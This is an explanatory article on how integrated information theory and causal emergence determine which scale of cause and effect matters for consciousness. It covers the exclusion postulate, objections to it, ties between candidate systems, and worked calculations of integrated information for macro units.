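# Which scale of cause and effect matters for consciousness, according to integrated information theory and causal emergence

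## What it means to choose a scale, and why it matters

Scientists describe the same physical object at many scales. A neuron is a collection of molecules, a single cell that either fires or stays silent, and part of a minicolumn (a narrow vertical column of neurons in the cerebral cortex). A computer chip is a set of transistors, a network of logic gates that compute simple functions such as AND and OR, and a machine that runs a program. These descriptions do not conflict, and a researcher can usually pick whichever suits the job.

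For consciousness, the choice of scale may not be up to the observer. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began to publish in 2004, is an attempt to specify mathematically which physical systems are conscious, how conscious they are and what their experience is like. According to IIT, a conscious system is conscious at one particular scale, regardless of which scale an observer finds convenient. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) ask which scale that is in the brain. The units might be synapses, neurons or groups of neurons, and their relevant states might be defined over one millisecond, a hundred milliseconds or a second.

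Causal emergence, a related line of research, concerns causation in general. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi introduced it in 2013, claiming that a coarse description of a system can carry more information about causes and effects than a fine one. IIT depends on something like this being true. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that if causal power were always greatest at the finest scale, there would be no point in searching the coarser ones.

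### Three choices in one

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) divides the choice of scale into three decisions. The first is what the units are, such as molecules or whole neurons. The second is the time step, which is the gap between one state of the system and the next. The third is what counts as a state of each unit. For example, a researcher could record how many spikes a group of neurons produces in a 30-millisecond window, or only whether it produces more than ten. The units and the time step are the same in both cases, but the definition of a state is different.

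The three choices together make up a grain. The finest grain at which anyone can manipulate and observe a system is its micro grain, and coarser grains are macro grains. A macro unit may combine several micro units, several time steps, or both. In the framework of Marshall and colleagues, a grain need not be uniform, so one system can contain both large and small units.

Even tiny systems offer many choices. Two micro units that can each be on or off can be treated as a single on/off macro unit in 14 ways if the macro state depends on one time step, and in 65,534 ways if it depends on two successive steps.

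### Describing what a system does

To compare grains, researchers describe a system's causal behaviour at each grain with a transition probability matrix (TPM). This table gives the probability of each next state after they set the system to each current state.

One example in *Intrinsic units* has two units, A and B, each of which acts roughly like an unreliable AND gate. If both units are on, each has a 95 per cent chance of being on at the next step. Otherwise each has a 5 per cent chance, or 6 per cent if it is off while the other is on. Given the current state, the two units update independently, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the probability of each joint next state.

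| State now | Next: neither on | Next: only A on | Next: only B on | Next: both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| Only A on | 0.893 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| Only B on | 0.893 | 0.057 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| Both on | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

These probabilities describe what follows when someone puts the system into a state from outside, an intervention that the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(x). Watching the system run is a poorer guide. Left alone, this pair spends about 88 per cent of its time with neither unit on and under 3 per cent with both on, so an observer would see little of the behaviour in the bottom row. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a gate that copies its own state at every step. If the gate starts on, it stays on for ever. An observer would never see what follows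 when it is off, and so could not tell whether being on now affects whether it is on later.

Measuring causal strength also requires deciding how often to set each state. Researchers in this field usually set them all equally often. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, likens this to a randomised trial, in which the experimenter assigns treatments so that the subjects' own habits cannot distort the result.

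### Building a coarser unit

*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) distinguishes two ways of getting from micro states to macro states. One is coarse-graining, which averages or counts the states of the constituents and ignores which constituent is in which state. Temperature is an example, since many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature.

The pair in the table can be coarse-grained into one macro unit that is "on" if both units are on and "off" otherwise. To set this macro unit to "off", a researcher sets the pair to each of the three matching micro states equally often. Averaging the top three rows then gives a 99.7 per cent chance that "off" leads to "off". The bottom row gives a 90 per cent chance that "on" leads to "on". The two unreliable AND gates at the micro grain therefore form one macro unit that mostly keeps its state.

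Black-boxing suits objects whose parts do different jobs. In a neuron, the synapses receive signals, the cell body passes them on and the axon hillock sends out the spike. Averaging over these parts would blur what each does. Black-boxing instead defines the neuron's state by its output and ignores the rest, because other cells receive only the spike. In a small example from the same 2018 paper, five micro elements form one box and only the fifth sends signals out. If the fifth element is on three steps after an input arrives, the box is on, whatever the states of the other four. To belong in the box, those four must still contribute causally to its output.

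### Determinism and degeneracy

A macro table can look tidier than the micro table beneath it, and two quantities measure this difference. Determinism is how reliably a state leads to one particular next state. Degeneracy is how far different states lead to the same next state. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) connect these quantities to the older ideas of sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient if the effect follows whenever the cause occurs, and determinism generalises this idea. Degeneracy is high when causes are not necessary, because other causes would have produced the same effect.

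Both quantities rest on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. For a system with *n* states, all set equally often:

- determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows of the table) / log₂ *n*
- degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average row) / log₂ *n*

Determinism and degeneracy each run from 0 to 1. If every state leads to a different next state, determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0. If every state leads to the same next state, both are 1. The system is then perfectly predictable, but setting its state makes no difference to what happens next.

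For the pair A and B, determinism is about 0.70 and degeneracy about 0.35. The degeneracy arises because three of the four starting states usually end with neither unit on. Coarse-graining groups those three states together, which raises determinism to 0.76 and lowers degeneracy to below 0.01. But the macro unit has only two states where the pair had four, so there are fewer alternatives to tell apart. Effective information, the measure on which Hoel and his colleagues first built causal emergence, accounts for both the improvement in determinism and degeneracy and the loss of states.

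### The reductionist default

Many scientists would say that a coarse description has no causal importance of its own. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls this the null hypothesis of reductionism. Under this hypothesis, the micro level contains all the information, and macro descriptions are useful only because people lack the computing power to do without them.

The best-known argument for this outlook is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument, which appears in Kim (1999), *Making Sense of Emergence*. It starts with a mental property, such as pain, that arises from a neural property and seems to cause a later event in the brain. The neural property is enough to guarantee the pain, and the pain is supposedly enough to guarantee the later event, so the neural property is enough to guarantee that event by itself. The pain therefore plays no causal role unless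 it reduces to the neural property.

Kim accepted that large objects and complex systems have new causal powers that their parts lack. A falling one-kilogram vase has effects that none of its parts could have, because no part of it weighs a kilogram. He directed his argument at properties that supposedly arise from an arrangement of parts without being reducible to it, with consciousness as the main example.

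The argument is hard to keep within those limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* entry extends the worry to any property that different physical systems can realise in different ways, which includes much of biology and geology. Block (2003) argues in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* that if each level loses its causal power to the one below, and physics has no bottom level, then nothing causes anything. He rejects the principle that a sufficient cause at one level excludes a sufficient cause at another.

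Researchers on IIT and causal emergence accept part of Kim's picture. In Hoel's 2016 paper, for instance, the micro level completely fixes every macro description of a system. The researchers disagree with Kim about whether this settles where causation is strongest, and they try to answer that question by calculating causal strength at each scale.

### What depends on the answer

In IIT, the same comparison determines both the boundaries of a mind and its scale. A conscious system must have more integrated information than any other system that shares parts with it, whether larger, smaller, coarser or finer. Marshall and colleagues use this rule to explain how individual brains can be conscious while nations are not. By the same rule, if a group of people ever formed a system with more integrated information than any of their brains, the group would be conscious and its members would not.

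The grain also determines which changes in a brain would alter experience. Suppose, as in an illustration from Marshall and colleagues, that the units are minicolumns and each one's state covers about 30 milliseconds. A drug that shifted spikes by a millisecond or two, without changing any minicolumn's macro state, would change the brain's activity but not the person's experience. If the units were single neurons and the time step were one millisecond, the same drug could change what the person felt.

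For a computer, choosing a scale includes deciding whether to judge the hardware or the program. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, which gives them a reason to look at the program. On their view, humans, octopuses and aliens could all be in pain despite very different bodies, as long as each has an internal state that plays the right role. A chip running the right program might then be in pain too. IIT gives a reason to look at the hardware. Barrett and colleagues describe it as a non-computational theory, in which a system's consciousness depends on its physical causal structure at the grain where integrated information is highest. Two machines running identical software could therefore differ in consciousness because their circuits differ.

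### The main positions

Reductionists hold that all causation happens at the finest level and that any coarser description is a convenient summary. Functionalists hold that what matters is how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Proponents of IIT hold that exactly one grain counts, the one with the most integrated information. They call this requirement the exclusion postulate.

In the original theory of causal emergence, the causally relevant scale is the one with the most effective information, and it can be a macro scale. Hoel has since replaced that theory with one in which several scales of the same system contribute to its causal workings at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has objected that the macro scale's advantage depends on setting all states equally often. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that the average information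 is no higher at a macro scale when states occur at the frequencies observers see. Barrett and colleagues doubt that a single relevant scale can be identified at present, because IIT's formulas do not yet give a definite answer for real physical systems such as brains.

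## Integrated information theory's case for exactly one scale

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory. It starts from the fact that experience exists, then lists five properties that it claims every conceivable experience has. These claims are IIT's axioms. Each has a matching postulate, a requirement on the physical system that has the experience (its substrate).

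| Property | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: its substrate must... |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is specific | pick out one particular cause state and effect state |
| Integration | is a unified whole | do so as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately |
| Exclusion | is definite | do so as one definite set of units, at a definite grain |
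| Composition | has a structure | contain subsets of units with causes and effects of their own |

Albantakis and colleagues accept a property as an axiom only if nobody can conceive of an experience without it. They leave out space, the flow of time and the sense of self because people can conceive of experiences without them, and sometimes have such experiences in dreams, during meditation or on drugs.

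In the postulates, "physical" means only that something can both undergo and produce changes, which a researcher establishes by manipulating it and observing the result. The postulates do not follow logically from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an inference to a good explanation, which is judged by how simply and precisely it accounts for the facts.

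In the current version of the theory, the argument about scale concerns system integrated information (φs), which measures how far a system specifies its own cause and effect as a whole, beyond what its parts do. The theory uses φs to determine which systems are conscious. A separate quantity, structure integrated information (Φ), measures how much consciousness a conscious system has.

### The argument for one border and one grain

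Suppose someone wakes up and sees a bedroom wall, a bed and their own body. The experience includes that whole scene, not just the left half, and it excludes the wall behind the person's head. Experience is definite in the sense that it has specific content, no more and no less.

IIT requires the substrate to be definite too, made up of certain units and no others, at a definite grain. But a brain contains many overlapping systems with some integrated information, and the same tissue can have some whether it is described cell by cell or column by column. IIT therefore needs a way to select among these candidates.

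Albantakis and colleagues choose among candidate systems by the principle of maximal existence: "what exists is what exists the most". Under IIT's integration postulate, irreducibility is what makes many units one system. Since φs measures irreducibility, they argue, the candidate with the highest φs has the strongest claim to exist as one system. This candidate is called a complex, and according to IIT, no system that overlaps it exists as an entity in its own right.

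In one of the theory's examples, three units A, B and C influence one another. The pair AB has a φs of 0.17 ibits (a measure defined by the theory), all three together have 0.13, and A alone has 0.04. AB has the highest of these values, so it is a complex, and neither the trio nor A alone is conscious. The researcher then sets A and B aside and searches the remaining units for the next complex. Applying this procedure everywhere produces complexes that do not overlap. Barrett and colleagues describe the result as a tiling of space and time, in which every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex at any moment, though most complexes are tiny and have almost no experience.

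To support choosing the scale with the highest value, Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that physicists also rely on principles that pick out an extreme value, such as the principle of least action, which selects the path a moving object takes. The comparison is limited because an object follows only one of the paths being compared, whereas a neuron and the minicolumn containing it are both present, and a neuroscientist can manipulate either. IIT therefore needs a further reason to say that only one of them is a unit of the conscious system.

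Proponents base their case for a single scale on causation. Tononi and Koch argue that if a mechanism makes a difference within one complex, treating it as part of a second, overlapping complex would count the same difference twice. Marshall and colleagues apply a similar rule inside a complex, where two macro units may not share micro constituents. The reasoning resembles Kim's exclusion argument, except that Kim attributes causation to the lowest level, while IIT attributes it to whichever level is most irreducible.

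It also shares a weakness with Kim's argument. Double counting is a mistake when someone is adding up a total, but someone who says that a neuron contributes to the workings of two overlapping systems is not adding anything up. Anyone who agrees with Block that sufficient causes at different levels do not compete can accept both contributions.

Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, finds a different gap, in the use of Occam's razor to defend exclusion. Earlier work on IIT relied on a version of the razor that says not to multiply causes unnecessarily, but the facts might require two causes. Moon instead argues from mechanisms, the sets of units that contribute to an experience. If one mechanism contributed to a single experience in two ways at once, say as red and as blue, both colours would have to fill the same spot. If it contributed to two experiences, they would share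 part of their substrate, and Moon expects them to blend, as when a person with synaesthesia hears colours. Either result would conflict with the axiom. The claim about blending is doubtful, since two experiences might share neurons without either feeling blended.

### How the claim about grain developed

In 2014, the exclusion axiom itself included grain. Tononi and Koch wrote that each experience has one speed as well as one set of contents. It lasts perhaps a hundred milliseconds, and no experience lasting a microsecond or an hour accompanies it. They concluded that a mechanism cannot have effects at a fine grain and additional effects at a coarser one. If the coarse effects are more irreducible, they exclude the fine ones. For human consciousness, Tononi and Koch thought the relevant level was probably neurons over about 100 milliseconds, not molecules over nanoseconds.

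Integrated information theory also implies, oddly, that the time windows of successive experiences should not overlap if the experiences involve the same neurons. The apparent stream of consciousness would then be a series of snapshots.

By 2023, grain had moved from the axiom to the postulate. The axiom is now only that experience is definite, and Albantakis and colleagues require the substrate to have a definite grain of units, updates and states. Tononi and Koch looked for the maximum of Φ, but the current theory uses φs to find the complex and Φ only to measure the complex's amount of consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues consider candidate units from brain regions down to quarks, and updates from minutes to microseconds or less, but they only outline how to construct the coarser units.

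In 2026, Marshall and colleagues supplied the construction that made it possible to compare φs across grains. They allow large and small units in the same complex, so "exactly one grain" now means that each unit has a definite grain and that no rival way of dividing up the same matter is also conscious, rather than that all units share one grain. They also define a macro unit's state by looking back over a sliding window, so the state can change at every micro update, which fits poorly with the snapshots of 2014.

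Proteins, synapses or single neurons might each mark a local peak, where φs is higher than at most finer or coarser grains but not the highest overall. Marshall and colleagues call the units at such peaks extrinsic. Neuroscientists need these units to explain how the brain works, but according to IIT these units do not contribute to what the experience is like.

### Whether introspection supports exclusion

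Barrett and colleagues regard exclusion as arguably the only one of IIT's axioms that is not obvious from introspection, though they consider it a reasonable assumption. People can introspect only their own experience. Someone looking at a room can tell that their experience includes the whole room, but not whether part of the same brain also supports a separate experience of the left half, because that experience would belong to a different subject. People can therefore check the axiom only as a claim about the content of one experience, whereas the postulate limits how many experiences a piece of tissue can have.

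The philosopher Tim Bayne questioned IIT's axiomatic foundations more broadly in 2018. Mørch (2019) argues in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* that such objections weaken the philosophical case for IIT but do not show that the theory is false. At most, they lower confidence in it to the level the experiments justify.

This defence supports exclusion less well than it supports the rest of the theory. In the best-known experiments, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response, which is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakeful rest. Barrett and colleagues count these results as support for the information and integration axioms. The experiments do not test whether a system that overlaps the conscious one is also conscious.

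### Whether definite contents require one grain of units

A critic could accept that experience is definite but deny that this establishes its grain. Marshall and colleagues observe that people watching a film at 30 frames a second are conscious of motion and not of individual neurons firing. This observation is evidence about the contents of experience and perhaps its speed, but it provides little evidence about the size of the units, because a researcher could define states over 30 milliseconds for neurons, minicolumns or larger groups.

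IIT's best argument for a single scale rests on its central identity claim. According to Albantakis and colleagues, an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects that its substrate specifies, and every feature of the experience corresponds to a feature of that structure. If researchers analyse the same tissue as neurons and as minicolumns, they get two different structures, and one experience cannot be identical to both. So if the identity holds, each experience has one scale.

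But the tissue might then have two experiences, one at each grain, and the identity claim does not rule this out. IIT can rule it out only by returning to the principle of maximal existence or the ban on double counting, the parts of the argument that critics are most likely to reject.

Barrett and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan, who argue that a single timescale misses the nested character of experienced time. A listener, for example, can hear a note as part of a phrase and the phrase as part of a melody. Defenders of IIT can reply that the length of an update need not match the length of what a person experiences. Tononi and Koch held that even a snapshot could include motion, and later IIT researchers have tried to explain the feeling that time flows using neurons connected in a one-way chain. If that explanation works, an experience with several nested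 durations would not need units at several timescales, although IIT would still have to explain the nesting.

### Dependence on the surroundings

Mørch's main objection is that exclusion makes consciousness depend on things outside the conscious system. Being the tallest person in a room is an extrinsic property, because a taller person can walk in, whereas a person's height is intrinsic, because it doesn't depend on their surroundings. Having the maximum of integrated information is like being the tallest, while consciousness seems more like height.

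She illustrates this with an enormous network of brains. Ten brains connected in a grid have some integrated information as a group, but far less than each brain has alone. In IIT, the integrated information of a suitably connected grid grows with the number of its elements. If engineers kept adding brains, the grid might come to have more integrated information than any single brain, perhaps when they added the trillionth. All the other brains would then lose their separate consciousness at once, even though the new brain would have no causal effect on the vast majority of them.

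Tononi has replied to Mørch that any noise in the connections would cap the grid's integrated information, so real brains might never reach the threshold. Mørch answers that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that a grid of simpler conscious elements could exceed its members' integrated information even in a noisy world. Blackmon (2021) similarly concludes in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* that one system could be conscious while an exact physical duplicate of it is not.

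Barrett and colleagues think the objection misunderstands what IIT means by "intrinsic". On their reading, consciousness is intrinsic because it does not depend on an external observer's point of view, but matter outside the system can still make a difference to whether the system is conscious. The wording of IIT 4.0 supports this reading, since Albantakis and colleagues contrast what exists for the entity itself with what exists from an observer's perspective. This answers the charge that two of the axioms contradict each other, but it is still strange that a distant connection could end someone's experience without affecting their brain.

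Mørch's own defence of IIT is that almost every theory of consciousness faces a version of this problem. She identifies three claims that cannot all be true:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- Consciousness consists of more basic properties.

Suppose a brain would remain conscious if it lost one neuron. If consciousness is intrinsic and consists of facts about neurons and their connections, then the rest of the brain is already conscious while that neuron is in place. The brain therefore contains a second conscious system that overlaps almost entirely with the first.

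Blackmon argues for giving up exclusion to save intrinsicality in IIT. Mørch warns that parts of brains, whole brains, social groups and even the solar system would then have overlapping experiences. She suggests that the best option for IIT might be to deny the third claim and treat consciousness as something over and above the basic properties, a view that many philosophers would find hard to accept.

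Her objection applies more to borders than to grain. Whether a brain has more integrated information when measured over neurons or over minicolumns depends mainly on how that brain works, not on whether it belongs to a larger network. A theorist could in principle keep one grain for each system while allowing conscious systems to overlap, but would then have to abandon the argument from double counting.

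### Group minds and sudden changes

Schwitzgebel (2026) objects in *AI and Consciousness* that, on standard versions of IIT, any amount of consciousness could appear or vanish because of a single bit of information in a system's surroundings. This could happen even if that bit is not currently influencing what happens inside the system.

Proponents use the same feature of the theory to deny that nations are conscious. Tononi and Koch illustrate the point with a small model, calculating a Φ of 0.19 for each of five complexes and 0.03 for the larger system the complexes form.

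They also accept that a group mind could replace the minds of its members. If a future device linked two brains more and more closely, strengthening the link slightly near the threshold would turn two minds into one.

Tononi and Koch predict the reverse within one head. The two halves of the brain communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres. If these fibres gradually weakened, one mind would split into two at a particular moment, after a minimal change in the traffic between the halves. Tononi and Koch cite patients in whom this connection no longer works and who seem to some researchers to have two streams of consciousness. Such patients are evidence that a mind can divide, but not that it divides at a sharp threshold, which is the part Schwitzgebel finds hard to believe.

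A rule that selects only the highest-scoring candidate can switch abruptly between two candidates with nearly equal scores, including candidates at different grains. If a brain's φs were almost the same when calculated over neurons as over minicolumns, a slight change in noise could shift its experience from one grain to the other, possibly without changing the person's behaviour.

### When candidates tie

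Exclusion needs a single winner, and in symmetrical systems there may not be one. Imagine three identical units A, B and C, all switched off, with equally strong connections between every pair. By symmetry, the pairs AB, BC and AC must have the same φs. Suppose, for illustration, that the values are as follows:

| Candidate | φs (ibits) |
|---|---|
| Each pair: AB, BC, AC | 0.20 |
| All three units: ABC | 0.12 |
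| Each unit alone | 0.02 |

IIT requires a complex to have a strictly higher φs than every system that overlaps it. AB fails because it shares B with BC, which has the same φs. The other pairs fail for the same reason. The trio and the single units fail because each overlaps a pair with a higher φs. If this requirement were the whole definition, these three connected units would contain no complex.

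Albantakis and colleagues add a rule that when the highest-scoring systems tie and all of them overlap, the complex is the next best system that is unique. Here the complex is the trio, which scores 0.12. The rule gives a definite answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle of maximal existence, because by IIT's own measure the trio exists less than any of the three pairs it excludes. The best defence is that a substrate has to be definite before its φs can count, and nothing favours one pair over another.

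The answer is also sensitive to small changes. If a slightly stronger connection raised AB's value to 0.201 without changing the other values, AB would become the complex and C would be left out. Exact ties are probably rare in real matter, where no two connections have the same strength. Near-ties may be more common, and in those cases a tiny difference determines which units share an experience.

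A tie also arises in one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, a circuit of eight units in two mirror-image halves. At the micro grain, the highest φs is 0.135, shared by a set of four units and others symmetrical with it. The tie has no consequences because a system of two macro units, one for each half, has a higher φs of 1.118. Coarser units can remove a tie by combining the interchangeable parts, but this isn't guaranteed.

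Two grains can tie as well. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" of a macro unit never changes φs, so every definition of the unit's state ties with its relabeled version. This tie is harmless because the two definitions differ only in name. A more serious tie could involve two interchangeable micro units, A and B. Defining the macro unit as on whenever A is on might give the same φs as defining it as on whenever B is on. If those two definitions tied for the maximum, IIT would need another rule to determine whether switching A on changed the macro state, and with it the experience.

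Moon discusses ties inside a complex. In the version of IIT current in 2019, each mechanism contributed to experience through the cause and effect that it specified most irreducibly. When several causes or effects tied as most irreducible, the theory could not identify which of them was the quality the subject felt. Krohn and Ostwald had named this problem "quale underdetermination".

IIT 4.0 can break some of these ties. If a system specifies two states with equal intrinsic information, the theory selects the one with more integrated information. Similarly, a mechanism's causes and effects count only if they agree with the state that the system specifies as a whole. But perfectly symmetrical candidates can be equal on these further criteria too, which leaves the tie unbroken.

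## How integrated information theory computes the winning scale

To find the winning grain, a researcher needs a formula for φs, rules about which macro units to allow, and a method for deriving those units' behaviour from that of their constituents. Albantakis and colleagues published the formula in 2023, and Marshall and colleagues published the rules and the method in April 2026. In the same month, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) changed the formula in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, and the macro unit in the simplest example, which had won easily under the old formula, narrowly lost under the new one.

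### The formula for φs

φs describes a system in its current state, so the same circuit can score differently when its units are on and when they are off. The calculation first identifies the next state that the current state does most to bring about. For each possible next state *e*, the researcher calculates:

- intrinsic information = p(*e* given *s*) × log₂ [p(*e* given *s*) / p(*e*)]

Here p(*e* given *s*) is the probability of *e* after someone sets the system to its current state *s*, and p(*e*) is the average probability of *e* when someone sets every state equally often. The logarithm, called the informativeness, measures how far the current state raises the probability of *e* above that average. The probability in front of it is called the selectivity. The system's effect state is the next state with the highest product of selectivity and informativeness. This product is measured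 in ibits, so an ibit is a bit multiplied by a probability.

Selectivity penalises randomness. If a unit is certain to be on at the next step and would be on half the time by chance, it has 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 ibit. Adding a second unit that behaves like a fair coin gives each joint next state that is still possible a probability of 0.5, against 0.25 by chance, so the product falls to 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 ibits. The coin would leave the total at 1 bit in ordinary information theory, but in IIT it lowers the total because the system as a whole has to specify one state, and the coin spreads the probability over two.

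The calculation for causes makes the same comparison for earlier states. Selectivity is the probability that a state *c* came before the current state, assuming every earlier state was equally likely. Informativeness is how much *c* raises the probability of the current state above the average.

The next step tests whether the system does all this as a whole. The researcher cuts the system into parts, replacing each severed connection with a random signal that is on half the time, and measures how much the cut lowers the probabilities:

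- φ(effect) = p(*e* given *s*) × log₂ [p(*e* given *s*) / p(*e* given *s*, after the cut)]
- φ(cause) = p(*c* given *s*) × log₂ [p(*s* given *c*) / p(*s* given *c*, after the cut)]

The value for that cut is the lower of the two, because IIT requires a system to have both a cause and an effect within itself. A cut can also run in only one direction, severing a part's outputs but not its inputs. A part that sends signals to the others but receives none back is therefore not really part of the system, and any system without feedback has a φs of zero.

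A system can be cut in many ways, and IIT uses the weakest cut, on the principle that a system is only as integrated as its weakest point. The weakest cut is the one with the lowest value after dividing by the number of connections it severs. Without this division, the search would tend to pick cuts that isolate single units, which have few connections, and could miss a cut through the few connections joining two large halves. φs is the weakest cut's value before division. If several cuts tie, the researcher uses the one with the highest undivided value.

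### Which macro units count

Marshall and colleagues restrict which combinations of micro units and time steps count as macro units.

Every macro unit must have exactly two states. A unit with three or more would need internal mechanisms to distinguish them, and those mechanisms would add to the system's score at the macro grain even though no cut between macro units could affect them. The firing rate of a group of neurons therefore cannot serve as a unit's state unless it can be reduced to two levels, such as high and low.

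Macro units cannot share constituents or background units. Background units are outside the system and can carry signals between macro units when a macro time step lasts several micro steps. Each background unit can do this for only one macro unit, and a constituent of one macro unit cannot carry signals for another.

The constituents of a macro unit must also be what Marshall and colleagues call "maximally irreducible within". This means that their φs, when they are treated as a system of their own, must be above zero and higher than that of any other system built from the same constituents at the same time step or a finer one. In one of their networks, each unit alone has a φs of 0.024. Two unconnected units have a φs of zero as a pair, so they cannot form a macro unit. With a very weak connection, the pair still fails because its φs is 0.005, below 0.024. It qualifies only once the connection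 is strong.

This requirement is looser than the one for a complex, because a unit only needs a higher φs than anything inside it. Marshall and colleagues justify the difference by saying that the complex, rather than its units, exists in its own right, so the units' borders should be wherever they make the complex's φs highest.

A macro unit can also consist of intermediate units that are themselves built from smaller ones. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that such hierarchies help large systems become complexes. A system of many small units tends to have places where a cut does little damage, and its probabilities spread over a huge number of states. A few well-integrated larger units can avoid both problems.

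### How the rules changed

Before these rules were introduced, *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016), by Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, showed that integrated information can peak at a coarse grain. It measured integrated information with Φ, which IIT used at the time to choose the scale. The examples were simplified neuron-like systems with noisy or degenerate behaviour, and the macro units were coarse-grainings.

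In 2018, Marshall and colleagues used black-boxing to get a higher Φ at a macro grain than at the micro grain in systems without noise. One example has three XOR gates, each of which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Signals between the gates pass through relays that delay them by one step. There are six relays, so the system has nine micro elements. At the micro grain, Φ is 0.25. If each gate and its two input relays form one box, and each macro step lasts two micro steps, Φ is 1.875.

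The boxes score higher than the individual gates because they capture how the gates work together. A single relay does not determine an XOR gate's next state, which also depends on the gate's other input. At the micro grain, the only mechanisms are the three individual gates. They constrain different elements, so a cut can damage one mechanism and leave the others intact. At the macro grain, the mechanisms are three pairs of gates whose constraints overlap across the whole system, so every cut damages all of them.

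Several things changed between 2018 and 2026:

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure that decides | Φ | φs |
| States of a macro unit | two or more | exactly two |
| Where cuts can run | between micro elements, even inside a macro unit | only between macro units |
| Test of the macro unit itself | its elements must contribute to its output | its constituents must be maximally irreducible within |
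| Grains with a local peak | have causal power of their own | matter only to outside observers, unless the peak is the highest |

The 2018 paper includes a network of 55 NOR gates, each of which is on only when all its inputs are off. Φ peaks at three grains in this network. It is 0.453 for the individual gates, 0.080 when they form 20 AND and OR gates, and 2.333 when they form five majority gates. A researcher who stopped coarsening when Φ first fell would have missed the highest value.

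Marshall and colleagues stopped cutting inside macro units because doing so contradicted their premise. If a system consists of macro units from its own perspective, testing its unity should not involve dividing those units. The new test of each unit's constituents replaces the old safeguard against building a unified system out of unconnected pieces.

But the new test also disqualifies the boxes in the XOR example. Each contains two relays that feed a gate, but the gate doesn't connect back to the relays, so the box's constituents have a φs of zero. The neuron in the 2018 paper's diagram also fails the test, because signals run through it in only one direction. A real neuron could be a unit under the 2026 rules only if its parts influenced one another in a loop.

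### From a micro table to a macro table

After choosing a set of macro units, Marshall and colleagues derive the units' TPM from the micro TPM in four steps.

1. Take one macro unit at a time and remove the influences that do not belong to the macro grain. Suppose unit 1 affects unit 3 only through components inside unit 2. Crediting unit 1 with that effect would use unit 2's components twice, so the researcher replaces those signals with noise.
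2. Multiply the remaining micro probabilities, one step after another, to get the probability of every sequence of micro states that could occur during the macro time step.
3. Account for the background. To calculate effects, start the background in its actual current state and let it change as the sequence runs. To calculate causes, use Bayes' rule to work out the probabilities of its earlier states.
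4. For each starting micro state, add up the probabilities of all the sequences that count as "on" and of all those that count as "off". Then average over the starting states that match the current macro state, and multiply the results for the separate macro units.

The averaging in step 4 depends on how a macro unit is set to a state. By convention, all the micro sequences that count as that state are imposed equally often. For example, a macro unit made from one micro unit over two time steps might count as on if the micro unit was on at either step. The sequences off then on, on then off, and on then on all qualify. Two of the three end with the micro unit on, so setting the macro unit to "on" means starting with the micro unit on two-thirds of the time and off one-third.

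When the time step is a single micro step, this convention is the one already used for the pair of AND gates, where "off" covers three micro states. It also means that the two grains weight the micro states differently. At the micro grain, researchers set the pair to each of its four states a quarter of the time. At the macro grain, they set it to "on" and "off" equally often, so both gates are on half the time and each of the other three states occurs a sixth of the time. Aaronson objects to this reweighting, but Marshall and colleagues accept it because they take the macro TPM to describe the system's own units, whatever it implies for the constituents.

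### Two AND gates, worked by hand

Suppose gates A and B are both off. At the micro grain, each gate alone has a φs of zero. While B is off, A has a 5 per cent chance of being on next whether or not it is on now, so its current state doesn't affect its next state.

The pair has a φs of 0.005, which comes from the cause side. The pair's table gives the chance of both gates being off next from each of the four starting states. If all four states are equally likely, the selectivity, which is the probability that both gates were already off, is 0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.893 + 0.893 + 0.0025) = 0.335.

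Cutting the connections in both directions makes little difference. Each gate's chance of staying off falls from 0.95 to 0.945, so the chance that both stay off falls from 0.9025 to 0.893. The calculation is then:

- φ(cause) = 0.335 × log₂(0.9025 / 0.893) ≈ 0.335 × 0.015 = 0.005

On the effect side, the selectivity is 0.9025 and the result is 0.014, so the lower of the cause and effect values is 0.005. Cutting in only one direction halves both the loss and the number of connections cut, so the two kinds of cut tie. The rule for ties selects the two-way cut.

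The pair can be treated as one macro unit that is on only when both gates are on. As before, averaging the rows of the pair's table gives the unit's behaviour. When the unit is off, it stays off with probability 0.99717, and when it is on, it turns off with probability 0.0975.

A single unit has no parts for a cut to separate, so its φs is its intrinsic information, which compares its behaviour with the average over its own two states. The average probability of being off next is (0.99717 + 0.0975) / 2 = 0.547, and log₂(0.99717 / 0.547) is about 0.865. The selectivity on the cause side is 0.99717 / (0.99717 + 0.0975) = 0.911.

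- φ(effect) = 0.997 × 0.865 = 0.863
- φ(cause) = 0.911 × 0.865 = 0.788

The macro unit's φs is 0.788, more than 150 times that of the pair. Marshall and colleagues tested all 14 ways of defining the unit's state and found that this one scores highest.

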